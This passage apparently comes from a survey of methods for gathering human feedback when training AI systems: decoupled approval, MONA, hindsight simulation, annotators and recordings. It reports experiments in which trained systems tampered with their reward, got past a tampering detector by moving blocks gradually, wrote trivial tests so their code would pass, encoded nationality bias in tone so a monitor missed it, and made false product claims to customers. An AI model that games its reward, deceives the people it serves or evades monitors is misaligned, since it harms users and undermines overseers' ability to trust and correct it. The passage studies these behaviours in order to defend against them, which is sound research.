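This works only if tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the question is about. A robot that convinces its owner that her flowers are weeds breaks this assumption, because it raises the score only for the flowerbed route. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. A change in the owner's general standards fits the assumption better, since an owner who has got used to bad deliveries becomes more lenient about everything. Even then, the assumption doesn't hold exactly for acceptability labels, because leniency can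 barely raise the score of a behaviour she already accepts 99% of the time.

The method was tested in a 3D game where the program collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the program's score, so the program can change its score by moving a block. The ranges in the table cover two learning algorithms.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
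| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a score that the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The program in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. The largest drop in tampering came from replacing reward with approval for single steps. A program trained this way no longer went looking for the blocks, but it would still throw one if it came across it on the way to an apple. Asking about a separate action removed much of the remaining tampering.

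The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier program. But when the researchers used it in training, the new program learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupling doesn't depend on recognising tampering, so disguising the tampering doesn't help the program.

The approval in these tests came from a neural network trained on the true reward, not from a person, and training took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to imagine the result of an action she never saw, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging what happened.

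### Judging each step by foresight

Some manipulation takes several steps. The delivery robot might turn its camera to the wall and then cut across the flowerbed. In ordinary training, turning the camera gets some of the credit for the quick and apparently clean delivery that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this connection. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At every step the policy maximises only

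reward for this step + approval for this step

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing its results. Later rewards never count towards an earlier action. Turning the camera earns only what the owner thinks of it when asked, and she has no reason to approve.

The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments where a system could cheat over several steps. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards in the two language-model tasks.

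In the programming task, a language model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model passed fewer of its own tests but did better on independent ones, and this held over ten training runs with each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which may have affected what it learned.

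In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented, biased data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it did not, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded 0.4, although a monitor that read its summaries found almost no reference to nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

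The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the program can block the camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that MONA's developers released. With ordinary training, the program cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. However, the approval was ideal because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended.

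### What the approval may depend on

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the reward for that decision as the approval. The decisions again depended on nationality, because the model in training learned which tone would influence the fixed copy.

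They describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the cautious end, the overseer approves only steps that would help her if she had to finish the task herself. At the other end, she lets the system finish in the real world and approves whatever led to a high reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect it will often be best for her to predict how useful a step is, assuming the system will carry on, without observing what it does next.

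The drawback of MONA is that the system does not learn good plans that nobody can recognise beforehand. The MONA paper's example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first thought was a blunder. They understood how good it was only after the game. MONA can still improve on a human expert. If the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do after each step, a perfectly optimised MONA policy does at least as well as the expert.

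MONA also does not stop the system from misleading the overseer within a single step, for example with a flattering reply or a persuasive explanation of a bad action. The designer therefore has to keep the steps small enough for someone to judge. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems at the time and recommended better monitoring instead, except for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

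In practice, approval would also have to come from an imperfect source. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. A program that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

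### Asking after the consequences are known

A person who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the guess by asking for feedback once the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes can be slow or harmful, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the person does next and what happens as a result. The simulation of outcomes does not use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating.

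The main test was an online shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the three products only by asking a chatbot. Buying nothing is worth 0 to her, and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price that would have met her requirement divided by the price she paid. A language model simulated the customers whose comparisons trained the chatbot.

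After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, the chatbot received a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value to the customer fell to −0.71. It claimed, for example, that products had 8K resolution when they did not. With feedback given in hindsight, after a simulated outcome, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but the value to the customer rose to 0.18. Hindsight helped even when the simulator was inaccurate, and the value was still 0.12 when the small model being trained simulated the outcomes itself.

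Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

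| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost equal, so a trial that collected only those would have missed the difference. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o had the same weakness. In the simulated-hindsight experiment, participants spent imaginary money on requirements they had not chosen, and their answers tested the chatbots but did not train them. The experiment therefore shows that people noticed the benefit of simulated hindsight, but not that real hindsight ratings would train a chatbot equally well.

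The person also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if she sees N steps of consequences, the steps she does not see can change the difference in value between two behaviours by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible total of 10. A harm that arrives after 10 steps could easily reverse her answer.

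### When to ask before, and when after

Hindsight feedback and MONA lead to nearly opposite advice. Liang and colleagues distrust judgements made before the outcome because the system can inflate people's expectations. Farquhar and colleagues instead distrust judgements based on outcomes, which the system can arrange to look good. They acknowledge that hindsight can reduce flattery, but would rather address it in other ways than give a highly capable system a reason to manipulate results.

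The right method depends on whether the system can more easily corrupt the prediction or the result. A traveller should rate a flight booking after she reaches the airport, because she will find out there if the booking is false. In the programming task, the system writes the tests that define success, so a person should judge the tests before seeing how well the code does on them.

Feedback given in hindsight also fails when the outcome changes the person judging it, as in Armstrong's heroin example and Williams and colleagues' advice setting. Asking people beforehand avoids this, as long as the system explains the risks honestly. It is also the only option when a mistake is irreversible and nobody can simulate it well.

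A designer could train the system on ratings people give before they know the outcome, and use ratings they give afterward only for a check before release. If ratings fall sharply once people know what happened, as they did in the shop, the system has been raising false hopes. Because the later ratings would stay out of training, the system would not be directly rewarded for manipulating them. Retraining repeatedly until the system passed the check would weaken that protection.

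### Users or annotators

Paying annotators to judge a chatbot's replies prevents the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, as long as the chatbot can't tell who will judge each reply. An annotator is also less likely than the user to want a particular answer, but she doesn't know what the user was trying to do or whether the advice worked.

An AI judge may be unable to replace some of that knowledge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes this claim in its title. Its method includes revising chatbot replies both with users' comments and from the conversation alone. But users cannot always express what they know. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants often struggled to say what was wrong with a reply. One explained, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it".

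A user's next message can be more specific than a thumbs down, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from it. For example, someone who asks for a yes or no and receives a paragraph might reply that they had asked for only a yes or no. The program shows the model this complaint and checks which parts of the original reply the model would now be less likely to write, since those parts probably caused the problem. The method needs no rating, but it leaves the user as open to influence as before, since someone who believes a false booking confirmation will still say thank you.

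A company could let users point out problems and have annotators, with access to the tool's records, decide what counts as a good reply. Users would then influence which conversations annotators examine, but they would not directly influence the reward. A chatbot that deceived its users completely would still escape notice unless annotators also examined conversations chosen at random.

### Fixed questions and recorded behaviour

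If people answer every question before training starts, the policy can't influence who answers, what they see or what they come to expect. However, the reward model then learns only from early behaviour, which is why Christiano and colleagues' Pong player sometimes never learned to score.

Feedback collected in advance can also reward deception. In Liang and colleagues' shop, every chatbot learned from comparisons made before its training. One method trained the chatbot directly on the comparisons, and another used them to train a reward model that scored the chatbot's new replies. With immediate feedback, the value to the customer was −0.51 for the direct method and −0.71 for the reward model. Both chatbots learned to make false claims even though the comparisons were fixed, and optimising new replies against a reward model made the result worse.

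Designers can compromise by collecting answers in rounds. In each round, people judge a sample of the policy's latest behaviour, and the designer trains the policy on those fixed answers until the next round. If the designer writes the questions and picks the sample at random, the policy cannot influence which questions are asked. It can still change the behaviour people judge in the next round, including the alternatives in a comparison.

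Showing people a recording instead of letting them interact with the system prevents it from adapting to their reactions. A recorded chatbot cannot change its argument in response to an annotator's doubts, and she can pause, replay the recording and ask a colleague. But behaviour that was misleading when it was recorded is still misleading on replay. People misjudged the robot hand from recorded clips, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were judging finished answers. Recordings of real behaviour also come too late to prevent any harm it caused, so ReQueST asks people about invented behaviour instead.

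### Showing people more, and helping them judge it

The white lines around the robot hand worked by giving people more visual information. Liang and colleagues tested the same idea by varying how much of the outcome simulated customers saw. Showing them part of the outcome narrowed the gap between their ratings and the real value, and showing them all of it aligned the ratings with that value.

More information does not help a judge who doesn't understand what it means. The loan monitor could read everything the model wrote, but the influence of the applicant's nationality was in the tone. Only changing the nationality and comparing the decisions revealed it. Evaluators may learn more from being able to run such tests than from a longer record of one behaviour. Longer records also take more time to read, and evaluators miss more when they are tired.

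An AI assistant could read the record and point out what matters. Uesato and colleagues mention two such proposals: *amplification*, where the system in training helps its own supervisor, and *debate*, where the task is set up to make the supervisor's judgement easier. But an assistant that only predicts success can make oversight worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about loan summaries. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. She needs an explanation of how the step works as well as a forecast.

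Separating advice from grading may also help. *DeepInnovator* (2026) trains an AI research agent with one model that suggests improvements and another that decides whether the revised work is better, and argues that this prevents the agent from earning reward by repeating the commenter's phrases. The agent can still exploit the grader's mistakes. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), repeated revision can raise an AI evaluator's scores while the true quality falls, even without further training. For human evaluators, the equivalent would be an assistant that points to evidence and leaves the verdict to the person. This would be safer only if the person checks the evidence, since the assistant can also steer the verdict by choosing what to show.

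### The options side by side

In the table, M marks claims that researchers have measured or observed, and A marks claims that rest on an argument, a calculation or a proof. The measurements come from different tasks and often from simulated people, so they are not a basis for ranking the routes by how dangerous they are.

| Question or collection method | Ease | Information | Main routes of influence left open |
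|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability label | One behaviour to judge, but a steady standard to keep (A) | At most 1 bit with two classes; can locate the threshold (A) | Changing what the person expects (A) |
| Rating | Took longer than comparing in seven tasks (M) | Up to 3.3 bits on a ten-step scale (A) | Changing what the person expects (M) |
| Comparison | Fewer errors than scoring, mainly on factual tasks (M) | At most 1 bit without ties; gives order but no threshold (A) | Confident, wordy or flattering style (M, AI judges) |
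| List of yes-or-no questions | More agreement than on one general question (M) | Up to 1 bit per question (A) | Satisfying a weak grader without meeting the criteria (M) |
| Thumbs from users | Users answer while using the product (A) | Reflects real use, but mostly strong reactions (A) | Targeting susceptible users (M, simulated users) |
| Judgements from annotators | Can take minutes per answer (M) | Misses what only the user knows (A) | Convincing but false replies (M, with flaws in the training) |
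| All answers before training | Nobody has to answer during training (A) | Misses behaviour that appears later (M) | Exploiting the reward model's mistakes (M) |
| Recorded behaviour | The person can pause and replay (A) | Only what the recording shows (A) | Looking successful on camera (M) |
| Decoupled approval | The person must imagine actions not taken (A) | Enough for nearly full performance if approval is accurate (M, simulated approval) | Actions that raise only their own scores (A) |
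| MONA | The person must judge every step in advance (A) | Omits good plans that nobody foresees (A) | Misleading the person within one step (A) |
| Hindsight feedback | Needs a delay or a simulator (A) | Led to better purchases than immediate feedback (M) | Changing the person before she answers (M, simulated users) |
| Showing more of the behaviour | More to read or watch (A) | Exposes failures that looked like successes (M) | Signals hidden in tone (M, AI monitor) |
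| AI assistance | Less searching for the person (A) | Depends on the assistant's accuracy (A) | Steering the assistant or exploiting its blind spots (A) |
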